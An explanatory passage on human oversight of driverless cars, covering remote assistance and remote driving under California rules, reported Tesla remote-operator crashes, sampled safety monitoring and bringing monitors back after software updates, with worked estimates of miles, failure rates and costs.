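Companies can move people out of the cars without removing them altogether. California's rules distinguish two remote roles. A *remote assistant* gives the car information or a new goal when it encounters a situation it can't handle, but doesn't drive it. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

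Neither fully replaces a safety driver. A remote assistant can help when a car stops at a confusing roadworks site and requests help. But for failures that the car doesn't detect, an assistant who waits for requests has a catch probability close to zero. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the coming collision far too late to request help.

Remote drivers can also cause crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* cites Electrek's analysis of Tesla's federal reports, which describe five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In Dallas, an operator hit a parked SUV at 0.4 mph while steering a robotaxi past a concrete mixer. In Austin, another drove over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was aboard in the Austin crash and in one in January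 2026. The monitor did not prevent either crash.

Motorhead found that in four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. The automation had therefore failed to complete the trip, although it may have stopped safely. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often remote driving leads to a crash. Motorhead adds that two of the five reports mention the remote operator only in the written description, so a search of the driver-type field would have missed them.

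Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff send the car suggestions, which it can reject, and that they had not driven it remotely. The one exception is a tool that moves a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph, which the company said it had used only in training. Motorhead found no crash involving a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

Driverless cars can therefore still depend on people. An assessor needs to know how many requests for help the cars make, how quickly someone answers, and what happens if the connection fails. California asks manufacturers to describe the average and maximum delay between the car and the remote assistant. If each request takes two minutes and the fleet makes 300 an hour, ten people would have to work without a break to answer them all. If the fleet grew faster than its support staff, it could become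 less safe even if its software stayed the same.

### Supervising only some of the cars

A developer can also leave monitors in a random sample of cars. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 600,000 miles a day, and 50 of them carry a monitor. Those 50 cover 30,000 of the miles. If the cars make a minor error every 1,000 miles, the monitors can record about 30 a day, at a twentieth of the cost of supervising the whole fleet. The developer can also compare crash rates between cars with and without monitors that run the same software on the same streets in the same season.

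But the monitors protect only one mile in 20, and they can't measure very rare failures. If the cars have a hazardous failure every 10 million miles, the 50 monitors together would see one about every 11 months. Sampled supervision therefore suits a developer who no longer needs monitors to prevent harm but still wants information about minor errors.

To protect people, the developer could instead put monitors in cars entering a new city, driving near schools or running new software, where failures are more likely or more harmful. This prevents more harm per monitor, but the results will no longer represent the fleet unless the developer weights them, as with difficult test scenarios. Regulators can also limit the risk without bringing monitors back. The California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, speed or area of operation, or stop its cars from driving in certain weather.

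### Bringing the monitor back after an update

A decision to remove the monitor applies to a particular version of the system in particular conditions. California's rules partly reflect this. A manufacturer with a permit for driverless testing must complete 25,000 miles with safety drivers before it can apply to make certain changes to its operations. Completing those miles without a failure rules out failure rates above about one in 8,300 miles. This may be enough to catch an obvious new fault, but it cannot show that the changed system is as safe as the old one.

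No practical period of supervision could show that a new version's rate of deaths is acceptably low. Zhao and colleagues calculated that even slight doubt about a new version can add millions of miles to the distance required. Bringing back the human monitor is useful mainly for finding large, new faults before they hurt anyone. With 100 supervised cars, five days without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above one per 100,000 miles.

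The cost comparison can help decide which updates need a monitor. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an update makes the car fail once in 100,000 miles, again at $10 million per incident. For the first few days, a perfect monitor would prevent about $25 of expected harm an hour from that possibility alone. For a larger change with a 10% chance of such a fault, the figure would be $250. A retrained system for predicting what pedestrians will do probably needs a monitor, but a corrected street name may not.

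The developer also has to keep monitors available and keep their skills current. A safety driver who has spent six months away from the car has lost some skill, and seeded tests run before the break may overestimate how many failures they would now catch. Withdrawing monitors gradually makes it easier to bring them back, because a company that keeps 50 trained people on sampled supervision can send them first to the cars with new software.
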